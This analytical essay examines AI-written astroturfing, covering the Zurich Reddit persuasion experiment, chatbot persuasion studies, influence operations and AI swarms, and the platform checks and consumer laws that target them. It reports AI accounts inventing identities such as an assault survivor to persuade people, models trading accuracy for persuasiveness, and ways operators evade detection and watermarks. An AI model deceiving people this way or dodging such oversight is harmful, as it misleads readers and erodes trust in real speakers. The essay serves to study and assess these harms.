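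A delta can also mark a small change. In one of the researchers' examples, a discussion between humans, someone proposes higher pay for teachers in shortage subjects. One reply warns that this would cause resentment between departments, and the poster awards it a delta for raising factors they had ignored. The poster may still favor the proposal. Nobody checked a month later what any of the posters believed.

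The human baseline pools all commenters, including those who replied hastily, whereas each AI comment was the best of 16. Careless human comments explain only part of the gap, though. When the researchers compared the results with individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year, the personalized replies had a higher success rate than 99 percent of these users. They also had a higher success rate than 98 percent of a smaller group of experts, who had earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.

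Leaving out the deleted posts removed 55 percent of the sample. If people who dislike being challenged are more likely to delete their posts, those who remained would have been easier to persuade. But the deletions can't explain the whole gap either. If the three conditions were about the same size, the published rates imply roughly 70 deltas. Even if none of the 583 missing posts had produced one, the AI's rate would have been 70 out of 1,061, or about 7 percent, still more than twice the human rate. Some of the missing posts probably produced deltas, since The Decoder reports that the accounts earned 137 in all.

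The invented identities make the results harder to interpret. According to The Decoder, one account claimed to be a male survivor of sexual assault, and another claimed to have been a surrogate mother while arguing against a ban on paid surrogacy. Others posed as doctors, lawyers and members of ethnic minorities. A poster might award a delta because of the claimed experience, even if the argument is ordinary. The researchers did not separate the effect of these stories from that of the reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that AI argues better than an honest person. This matters less for judging astroturfing, because real operators would invent identities too.

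The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI-written replies can persuade people who want to hear the other side. It is much weaker evidence about other people who read the threads, because the researchers did not measure whether those readers changed their minds.

### The objections and the decision not to publish

The subreddit's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025 and called it "unethical psychological manipulation". The researchers had contacted them only after collecting the data. The forum's rules ban undisclosed AI comments, and none of the posters had agreed to take part, although the software's prompts to the models stated that users had given informed consent and donated their data. The moderators also complained that the team had switched to personalized arguments without another ethical review.

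Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, who called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen." The researchers said they had checked every comment for harm, but one account argued that people born with severe disabilities should be killed.

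The researchers defended the study by saying that disclosing the AI would have made it impossible, that people come to the forum for counterarguments, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but it judged the risks minimal and the findings too important to suppress. The team later decided not to publish the findings.

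The researchers were right that a label saying "written by AI" might have changed the result, but this justifies at most hiding the AI, not inventing a rape victim. They could have told the models to argue without claiming any personal experience. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had used a less intrusive method, testing its models on a downloaded copy of the forum. This method harms nobody on the forum, but it can't show whether the original poster would have awarded a delta.

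### Experiments with chatbots

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by recruiting people who know they are in a study. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi et al. (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When they gave GPT-4 basic facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, the odds that the opponent agreed more with its side afterward were 81 percent higher than in debates between two people. Without those facts, GPT-4 had no clear advantage over human debaters.

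*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, found that personal information hardly mattered. In it, 76,977 people in Britain each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Personalization increased the average change by less than half a point. This is probably the better estimate, given the size of the study, and it is consistent with the near-tie between the generic and personalized replies in Zurich.

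Opinions moved by 10.6 points when the researchers told the models to focus on facts and evidence, compared with 8.3 points when they told them only to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

The study also suggests that an operator doesn't need the best model. The researchers had a small version of Llama, which can run on a laptop, write at least 12 versions of each reply. They trained a second model to predict changes of opinion and used it to choose among the versions. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat a 2024 version of GPT-4o. So an operator who uses an open model to avoid monitoring might not lose much persuasiveness.

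*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with ordinary recruits, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Ordinary recruits moved opinions by 4.7 points, canvassers by 6.9, debaters by 8.3 and the AI by about 13. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent across the human groups.

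The debaters were competing for cash prizes and had spent about eight hours researching issues they chose themselves. The researchers then coached 43 of them for another eight hours, letting them practice against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. Their average effect rose to 9.7 points, still about 4 points less than the AI's.

Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from the amount it writes. It replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, whereas debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

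The effects also faded. Among participants who returned five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

In a separate test, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

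### Why a comment has less effect than a conversation

Paid participants in the 2026 experiments spent a median of 14 minutes in each political conversation, and the AI could answer their objections immediately. A forum comment may get a few seconds of attention from someone looking for something else. The software has no information about why that reader disagrees unless they reply, and other users may point out what is wrong with the comment.

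The 2025 study offers a closer comparison, because some participants read a 200-word message, short enough to post in a forum thread, instead of having a conversation. Talking with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than reading its message, a difference of 2.9 points. This implies that the message alone moved readers by about 7 points, and the figures for GPT-4.5 give almost the same result.

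Participants in a study are still more likely to read such a message to the end than someone on a forum. The effect on everyone who opens a thread is roughly:

average change in opinion = share who read the comment × change among those readers × share of the change that lasts

Suppose 10,000 people open a thread, and 5 percent of them read a planted comment as carefully as the participants did. If those 500 people move by 7 points, the average opinion of all 10,000 moves by 0.35 points. If only 15 percent of that change lasts for several months, as in the 2026 conversations with AI, the lasting change is about 0.05 points. The 5 percent is invented, but even if everyone read the comment that carefully, the lasting change would be only about one point.

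That might still seem good value at 40 cents a comment. An operator might also get a larger effect by reaching the same people many times, though Hackenburg and colleagues say this is an open question even for conversations. The tenth comment making the same argument may add less than the first.

Many real comments are much weaker than the 200-word message. Comments from High Five, the campaign in the Philippines, were typically no longer than ten words, too short for more than one claim. Nobody has shown that the figure of 0.3 points per claim applies to comments, but if it does, each of these would move a reader by that much at most. The Zurich comments were longer, and the accounts probably answered some of the replies they received, since they posted 1,783 comments on 1,061 posts. The Zurich exchanges were therefore more like conversations than like most of the comments in OpenAI's reports.

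### Making an opinion look popular

A ten-word comment contains hardly any argument, but a few hundred of them can make an opinion look popular. The comments under an article are often the best evidence readers have of what other people think. Readers who believe they are in the minority may stop speaking up, even if they don't change their minds. Communication researchers call this the spiral of silence.

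*The Disconcerting Potential of Online Disinformation* (Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle, 2021) reports a study of 2,353 people that tested the effects of pro-Russian comments on three political issues. The comments posed as the views of ordinary people. They changed some people's opinions and made people less certain of what they believed. Warning participants in advance prevented this only when the warning refuted the specific arguments in the comments, and then only for a short time.

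This is better evidence about astroturfing than the chatbot studies, because participants read comments instead of having a conversation. But the comments may have persuaded them through arguments rather than by suggesting that many people agreed. People in a study also can't scroll past comments as easily as they can at home.

Fake comments can mislead readers about how popular a view is only if they make up a visible share of the discussion. High Five's several hundred comments were probably too few to change the impression left by a discussion of 23,000 comments, but they would dominate a thread about a local election that otherwise drew 20.

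### Exposure to Russian accounts in 2016

Eady et al. (2023) studied a real campaign, the posts by Russia's Internet Research Agency on Twitter before the 2016 election. They linked Americans' survey answers to the accounts those people followed, and worked out who might have seen the posts.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) note in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that one percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and that the study found no detectable effects on opinions or turnout. Exposure was highest among strong Republicans, many of whom already opposed Hillary Clinton. The agency's total posts or views would therefore have been a poor measure of how many votes it could have changed.

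A study like this can't rule out small effects, and some American elections are close enough for a small effect to matter. It also covers only Twitter. Schroeder and colleagues add that the agency wanted to spread distrust and uncertainty as well as change votes, so it may have partly succeeded even if it changed no votes. Hired staff wrote the posts, and today's models might write better ones. But better writing would not have helped with the other 99 percent of users, most of whom saw few or none of the posts.

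### How far recent operations have spread

OpenAI rates the operations it exposes on the Breakout Scale, which doesn't measure opinions. Ben Nimmo, now an investigator at OpenAI, published the scale through Brookings in 2020. A Category One operation stays on one platform and doesn't spread beyond its own accounts. A Category Two operation either appears on several platforms without spreading or spreads on only one. A Category Three operation spreads on several. In Category Four, the content reaches audiences outside social media, for example through the mainstream press. Category Five requires a celebrity or another prominent person to amplify the content, and Category Six requires a consequence such as a change in policy or a risk of violence.

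| Operation | What OpenAI rated | Category |
|---|---|---|
| "Tech and Tariffs" (China) | Comments and cartoons on X | 1 |
| "Bogus Bylines" (Iran) | Social media comments | 2 |
| International Burke Institute (Russia) | Comments, Telegram channels and website | Low 3 |
| "Stop News" (Russia), as first rated in 2024 | Posts, videos and apparent partnerships | 3 |
| "Bogus Bylines" (Iran) | Articles under invented names | 4 |
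| "Dark Clark" (Russia) | Planted stories and a front organization | 5 |

The operations that depended mainly on comments have the lowest ratings. OpenAI put the Burke Institute in Category Three because there were some signs that its content had reached real audiences. Bot Mutiny reports that among the 30 covert operations OpenAI has exposed in two and a half years, those that placed content in real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

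Large view counts don't necessarily raise the rating, because it depends on whether people outside the operation pass the content on. "Stop News" had a YouTube channel with about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared the videos elsewhere or that the media had cited them. The main X account of "Stop News", "Newstop Africa", had 172 followers.

But a low rating doesn't prove that nobody changed their mind. Someone might read a comment and come to agree with it without ever sharing it. Equally, a journalist who reports a fake story to debunk it could help raise the operation's rating. The scale is useful for comparing how far operations spread, but it can't replace a survey of the people they reached.

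### The operation in Category Five

Of the operations OpenAI has disrupted, "Dark Clark" is the first it placed in Category Five. Its success had little to do with comments, and AI did only part of the work, so it is not good evidence that automated propaganda has become much more effective.

The operation's best-documented success was the story about Ukraine events in Peruvian schools, which began with a fake email. Lautman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* that the operators claimed to have received photographs from some of the schools. The story also drew a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament, which fits the definition of Category Five. None of this required a language model to persuade anyone in a comment section.

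The operators also ran a research organization called the Social Research Center. They hired real people in Latin America, who did the research in good faith, apparently unaware that they were working for Russians. Lautman says the center produced more than 60 articles, many of them original research.

In most cases, OpenAI did not see the operators using ChatGPT to create campaign material. But according to Antoniuk, they had it produce forged "leaks" and audio scripts, and some of these forgeries ended up online. Some of the operation's false claims became prominent enough for fact-checkers to examine and officials to deny. AI may therefore have saved the operators work and improved some of their forgeries. OpenAI thought this operation and the Iranian one closely resembled complex operations from before AI.

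### The debate about AI swarms

Most of the evidence so far comes from campaigns in which people ran ordinary fake accounts with help from a language model. Schroeder and colleagues argue that a new kind of campaign, the malicious AI swarm, could be much more effective. They define it as a group of AI agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, and adapt to how people respond. A swarm can also work across platforms and needs little human supervision.

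A swarm could, for example, join a city's parenting forum, its neighborhood groups and its political subreddits months before a vote on a new tax. The agents would talk about schools and restaurants until the regulars knew them. They would then express similar doubts about the tax, each in the style of its own group. Someone who belonged to several of the groups might conclude that people with little in common had independently reached the same view. Schroeder and colleagues call this "synthetic consensus". The swarm could also test many versions of its message and keep those that got the best response.

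Schroeder and colleagues say these harms are conditional and depend partly on how platforms are designed. In October 2026, Schroeder and Badji wrote in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that there is "currently no clear evidence" of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale, although the technology they would need is improving quickly.

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay think fears about generative AI and elections are overstated. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), they argue that it is hard to change many people's minds, whatever the technology. Voters have limited attention and already have more political content than they could read. They also rely on sources and loyalties they had before the campaign began. More or better-written propaganda therefore won't necessarily reach more people or change more votes.

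The two sides disagree mainly about whether operators were held back by the cost of writing or by a lack of readers. Swarms would remove the first obstacle, but if the problem was a lack of readers, a thousand more personas might only talk to each other. The campaigns that OpenAI exposed fit this second explanation, which is Simon and Altay's view, since the operators had plenty of text and few readers. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuades experts, but they also note that exposure may matter more for mass persuasion than how persuasive each message is.

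The best reply to Simon and Altay is that a swarm might earn attention instead of buying it. The Zurich accounts partly support this. They built up karma on a forum full of people who like to argue, and according to the researchers, nobody there raised concerns that AI was writing the comments. However, a researcher reviewed each comment, and the accounts replied to strangers who had asked for replies. They didn't have to keep up friendships for months or coordinate a message across several communities.

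For now, the evidence supports Simon and Altay's view of the effects of past campaigns. It is weaker evidence about swarms, because none of the studies above tested one. Most of it also comes from rich countries with established news media. Schroeder and Badji discuss Mali, where several actors compete to shape a fragmented information environment and few gatekeepers check what spreads. A fake consensus might have more influence there than in Britain, although models' weaker command of African languages could make it less convincing.

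### Trust in real commenters

Automated comments could do harm even if they persuade nobody, because readers may stop believing real people. After the Zurich experiment became public, Sara Gilbert, research director at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members of r/ChangeMyView would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could work if they didn't. A reader commented on Retraction Watch's article that they would become "unpersuadable" if AI comments became common, because they change their mind online only when they feel they are talking to a person.

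Most of this loss would fall on honest people. Suppose a forum has 99 real commenters and one fake, and readers who can't tell them apart start to take every comment 10 percent less seriously. The real commenters together lose about as much influence as ten people had before, which is far more than the fake's one share. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators may even want to be exposed for this reason. A government that can't persuade its critics' audience may be satisfied if that audience no longer believes anyone.

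Schroeder and colleagues expect trust to fall further as people realize how much online speech may come from AI, but neither they nor Gilbert and the moderators offer a measurement. Researchers could compare how often human comments on r/ChangeMyView earned deltas before and after April 2025. The rate for human comments during the experiment was not significantly different from the rate in the year before, so a sharp fall afterward would stand out. It still wouldn't prove that trust had fallen, because the best arguers might have left the forum.

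## What platforms, AI companies and laws do to the incentive

A countermeasure can discourage operators by changing any part of their expected gain. For example, most of Reddit's measures make accounts harder to keep, while consumer law increases what a company loses if someone exposes it.

### Proving that a human is behind an account

On March 25, 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced new rules in a post titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)", according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). Accounts that use automation in permitted ways get the label "App". Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that accounts that seem "fishy" must prove that a person is behind them, and that Reddit may restrict those that fail. Huffman said these checks would be rare.

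Reddit chooses which accounts to check for a human owner by their activity and by technical signs such as how fast they post. The owner can then verify with a passkey (a login credential stored on a phone or computer), Face ID or Sam Altman's World ID, according to Slashdot. Age-verification rules in Britain, Australia and some American states may require a government ID.

The checks make unattended accounts more expensive to run, but they add very little to the costs of an operator with staff. If a worker paid $5.47 an hour, the rate used in the earlier estimate, needs two minutes per check, getting all 193 accounts through would cost about $35, in a campaign that costs $3,991 with established accounts. Closing accounts raises the operator's costs far more. In the estimate, the same campaign cost 82 percent more when its accounts lasted half as long.

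Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) argues that the Zurich accounts on r/ChangeMyView would have passed Reddit's human-verification check, because researchers ran them and Reddit allows people to write with AI. This is probably right, since Huffman said the check was meant to confirm that a person exists, "not who that person is". A marketer posing as a satisfied customer could pass for the same reason. The check therefore targets unattended bots, which much astroturfing doesn't need.

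There is no good evidence yet that the checks have reduced anything. Reddit reported that exposure to spam fell 20 percent in the first quarter of 2026, but that quarter ended six days after the announcement, so other measures must have caused nearly all of the fall.

### Finding accounts that act together

Reddit also uses language models to look for coordinated deception that its older filters missed, according to TechCentral.ie's *Reddit deploys AI in fight against manipulation by bots* (2026). The company checks new accounts for warning signs as soon as they are created. These checks can make a commenting campaign less likely to succeed, by removing comments before people read them, and more likely to be exposed.

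Linking accounts is especially bad for large campaigns. Suppose each account has a 2 percent chance of being caught. If Reddit judges every account separately, an operator with 193 accounts loses about four. If one caught account always leads Reddit to the others, the chance of losing all of them is:

1 − 0.98¹⁹³ = 98%

With ten accounts, it would be only 18 percent. Links are less reliable in practice, but the example shows why an operator who fears them might run a smaller campaign.

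Reddit's published record against political operations is mixed. According to Novaknown, Reddit banned 944 accounts tied to Russia's Internet Research Agency in 2018. Of the 282 that had earned any karma, routine moderation had removed 145 before the investigation began. In 2019 Reddit banned 61 accounts and a subreddit linked to a Russian operation that had spread a leaked dossier on trade talks between Britain and the United States. It acted on information from the research firm Graphika, after the leader of Britain's Labour Party had used the dossier in an election campaign.

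Novaknown found no report of Reddit taking down an influence operation between 2024 and early November 2026, while X suspended more than 13,000 accounts in October 2026. Reddit may be missing operations or removing them without announcing it. It reportedly removes about 100,000 accounts a day, some of which could belong to political operators.

### Why Reddit doesn't check everyone

Huffman has said that Reddit's "product has always been human conversation", according to Social Media Today. Reddit sells advertising beside that conversation and licenses it to AI companies. Advertising brought in $847 million of Reddit's $895 million revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Novaknown reports, and Google reportedly pays $60 million a year for a license.

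Fake comments threaten Reddit's income from both advertisers and Google. Advertisers want to reach people, and Google has little reason to pay for machine-written text when it has its own models. Planted comments also compete with Reddit's advertising, because a mattress company that can promote itself in a thread for 40 cents has less reason to buy an ad. But Novaknown points out that Reddit earns from posts whether they are real or fake. In the short run, a fake thread that people enjoy reading is as good a place for an ad as a real one.

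Strict checks could also drive away real users. If Reddit asked everyone to prove they were human and 1 percent of them left, it would lose about $9 million a quarter, assuming revenue fell in proportion. Losing 1.7 percent would cost as much as the Google license brings in. Nobody outside the company knows how many people would leave, but the potential loss helps explain why Reddit checks only accounts it already suspects.

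Users object to identity checks on privacy grounds. People discuss illnesses, debts and violent partners on Reddit because their names aren't attached. PYMNTS's *Reddit Wants Users to Prove They Are Human* says that communities that depend on pseudonyms have historically resisted mandatory identity checks. Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian wrote that he didn't know how to sell face scans to redditors, according to Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem*.

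Reddit CEO Steve Huffman has promised that no verification system will reveal a user's real identity to Reddit, or their username and activity to an outside company (Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*). That answers part of the privacy objection, but users still have to trust the promise and the outside company. Hal Triedman, one of the Cornell researchers who studied planted recommendations, told 404 Media that a site could require biometric verification for every comment, though he wasn't advocating it. He said such measures become more disruptive as they get stricter.

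Reddit's limited check seems better for now than a universal one, which would burden every honest user and still wouldn't stop a company from paying a verified person to lie.

### What an account ban achieves

An operator banned by OpenAI loses its ChatGPT accounts but keeps its accounts on Facebook or Reddit. It can then download an open-weight model, which no company can switch off remotely. Text accounted for $102 of the $3,991 campaign, so even if the ban doubled the price of text, the total would rise by less than 3 percent. Musser likewise estimated that operators of larger campaigns would keep most of their savings after switching to an open model.

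Bans probably do more by exposing operators than by raising their costs, since a company that bans an operator can also publish what it found. But a ban also warns operators that someone is reading their prompts, and if they all moved to open models, investigators would lose their best evidence. So far, many have kept using ChatGPT. The companies report which accounts they closed, but not how many comments this prevented.

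AI companies have more power over planted recommendations, because they decide what their search tools repeat. Tingwei Zhang, Triedman's co-author, told 404 Media that this is "more their problem to solve" than Reddit's, since embarrassing answers hurt the AI companies. They may also have a legal reason to act, because a German court has ruled that Google can be liable for what its AI Overviews show.

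ChatGPT's citations of Reddit dropped suddenly in August 2026, and such a change can sharply reduce what a planted comment earns. In the earlier example, a planted mattress recommendation earned about $370 a month before moderation. If the tool retrieved it 86 percent less often, it would earn about $52. The drop also made honest advice from Reddit less visible. The programmer Simon Willison notes that OpenAI had announced an August 6 update to make one of its models "more reliable with facts", but it isn't clear whether this caused the drop.

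### The American rule on fake reviews

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) put its *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) into effect on October 21, 2024. According to Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026), the rule bans, among other things, fake reviews and testimonials (including AI-generated ones), paying for reviews that express a particular sentiment, and reviews by company insiders who don't disclose their connection. A company that knowingly breaks the rule can face a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation.

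Whether the rule covers a forum comment depends on how the FTC staff's guidance defines two terms. A consumer review must appear on a site or platform at least partly dedicated to consumer evaluations, and an ordinary Reddit thread may not meet that condition. A testimonial is an advertising message that people are likely to take for a customer's own experience or opinion, and it can appear on social media. A comment in which the mattress company's invented customer praises the mattress fits the definition of a testimonial well.

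The ban on fake testimonials may not apply to marketing agency staff who have used the product, as Trap Plan's staff did with the robot game, because their experience is real. But according to the guidance, the rule's insider provisions cover agency representatives, who generally have to disclose the connection. Paid influencers are not insiders under the rule. If they hide a payment, they may still violate the broader FTC Act, which doesn't normally allow civil penalties for a first violation.

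The rule gives Reddit little reason to look for fakes, because a site that merely hosts consumer reviews is not liable for them and has no duty to investigate. Competitors can't sue under the rule either, so only the government can enforce it against a company that posts fake reviews.

### Enforcement so far

The case closest to automated commenting involves TruHeight, a company that sold supplements it said would make children taller. In April 2026 the FTC alleged that bots had run fake profiles and posted software-generated comments on the company's Facebook and Instagram pages. In its complaint, the FTC counted more than 150 purchased profiles and quoted an email in which a founder complained to a contractor that "the bots are not sounding or looking like real people".

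The FTC charged TruHeight under both the new rule and the FTC Act, so it evidently considers at least some automated comments illegal. But TruHeight settled, so no court has tested that view, and the comments were on its own pages, not on an independent forum. They were also a small part of the case. *Concurring Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson and Meador, 2026) concentrates on the health claims and the fake reviews, and mentions the comments only in a footnote. The final order imposed a $4 million judgment, but TruHeight and its founders have to pay only $750,000 because, according to the FTC, they can't afford the rest.

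Other enforcement has mostly concerned conventional reviews. In December 2025, FTC staff sent warning letters to ten companies (Keller and Heckman's *FTC Warns 10 Companies*). In May 2026, the Justice Department and Illinois sued Premium Home Service, alleging that it had no repair technicians and that its staff and their relatives wrote fake reviews. The FTC said the company had created thousands of fake business listings and used invented five-star reviews to dilute real one-star reviews. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* describes the suit as part of a continuing increase in enforcement.

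An October suit against a company called Digital Forensics also included allegations of deceptive reviews, according to Newsroom America. In November the retailer SHEIN agreed to pay $100 million to settle FTC allegations, Newsroom America's *SHEIN to Pay $100 Million to Settle FTC Allegations* (2026) reports. The settlement covered shipping, customer service and claims about suppliers, as well as SHEIN's alleged suppression of negative reviews.

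The maximum penalty looks enormous. If each of 10,000 planted comments counted as a violation, it would be $531 million. But what matters to a seller is the likely penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. He and colleagues found about 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting fake reviewers over nine months. If the FTC made two out of 1,500 such sellers pay $750,000 each, the expected penalty per seller would be:

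(2 ÷ 1,500) × $750,000 = $1,000

This is only an illustration, because nobody knows how many sellers break the rule. But it suggests that bringing more cases would deter small sellers better than raising the maximum penalty, especially if they couldn't pay the current maximum. Large brands have more to fear because they can afford a large penalty and are more attractive targets.

None of these cases shows that companies now post fewer fake comments. The best evidence that any enforcement works comes from Amazon, which deleted reviews en masse in 2020 and eliminated much of what sellers had gained by recruiting reviewers.

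### The order against Rytr

The FTC also tried to act against a tool, the AI writing service Rytr, which could generate product reviews among many other things. The FTC's 2024 complaint alleged that some users had generated hundreds or even thousands of reviews. In December 2024 a final order banned Rytr from offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials. A year later the FTC, by then under different leadership, canceled the order, citing President Trump's AI Action Plan (Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025)). It announced the ten warning letters on the same day.

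The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* argues that a toolmaker can be liable in at least three situations: it supplies deceptive marketing material, its product is inherently deceptive, or it knows or has reason to know that a customer will use the product to deceive people. The complaint had not alleged that anyone published a fake review written with Rytr, and the service also had honest uses, such as drafting a review for a real customer to edit. The order says the original logic would let the FTC go after makers of pencils and typewriters.

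The comparison with pencils is a little generous to Rytr, because few honest people need thousands of reviews. But the FTC was right that a large number of drafts doesn't prove that anyone posted them. Its reasoning would protect a service like ReplyGuy less, because ReplyGuy posted promotional replies from its own pool of accounts and could hardly claim not to know that they were being published. Under the guidance on the reviews rule, agencies that create or sell fake testimonials can also be liable.

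Canceling the order against Rytr changed the cost of a campaign very little, because operators could use general chatbots to write reviews just as well while the ban was in place.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain's ban on fake reviews, part of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, took effect in April 2025. It forbids companies to write or commission fake reviews, and requires businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against them. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover without first going to court. The Act defines a review by its subject, whatever kind of site it appears on, so a forum comment about a made-up experience with a product could count. A separate provision forbids businesses to pose as consumers.

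EU consumer law has similar bans. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds transparency duties from August 2, 2026. One requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output so that software can recognize it as AI-generated. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers of systems already on the market until February 2027 to comply with this duty.

Marks on AI-generated text could make exposure more likely if they survived, but text is hard to mark durably. Pasting a comment into Reddit's text box removes any label attached to the file, and rewording the comment can weaken a pattern hidden in the word choice. The duty to mark AI-generated text also covers open-weight systems, but someone who runs a model privately may be able to remove the marking.

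A second duty requires whoever uses the AI to disclose that a text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform the public about matters of public interest. This could cover a political comment about electricity prices, but probably not a mattress recommendation. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. An operator might try to rely on this exception, although an invented persona can hardly take that responsibility.

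### Political comments and anonymity

Consumer law barely applies to political comments, because they don't sell anything. Other laws cover some of them, including a California law that has applied since 2019 to certain undisclosed bots.

| Law | Planted product comment | Planted political comment |
|---|---|---|
| FTC rule on reviews | Covered if it amounts to a fake review or testimonial | Not covered |
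| British and EU consumer law | Generally covered if a business poses as a customer | Not covered |
| California bot law | Covered if an almost fully automated account deceives people to make a sale | Covered if such an account deceives people to influence an election |
| EU AI Act's disclosure duty | Probably not covered | Covered if the text informs the public, unless the exception applies |

The California law would probably not cover a campaign in which a person approves each comment. It would also not cover automated complaints about data centers if the complaints had nothing to do with an election or a sale.

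American lawmakers can't simply require every political commenter to give a name. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court ruled that Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign literature violated the First Amendment. Ohio had fined Margaret McIntyre for leaving her name off leaflets she handed out against a school tax. She had written them herself but signed some only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", which would count as astroturfing on a small scale under a broad definition. The Constitution gives misleading advertisements much less protection than political leaflets, which is one reason the FTC can punish someone for posing as a customer more easily than a state can punish someone for posing as a voter.

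Lawmakers have more room to regulate payment. The Supreme Court has upheld requirements to disclose who funds election advertising, and since October 2025 the EU has required paid political advertisements to carry a label naming the sponsor. A similar rule for comment campaigns would require a contractor with fifty personas to say who hired it, which is the information readers most need to discount the message. Unpaid individuals such as McIntyre could stay anonymous.

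But such a rule would be hard to enforce without threatening anonymity. Investigators may have to identify an anonymous commenter before they can find out whether anyone paid for the comment, and a government could use the same power to identify its critics. The rule would also have little effect on the Chinese police teams that harassed dissidents abroad, since no foreign court is likely to make them disclose their employer.
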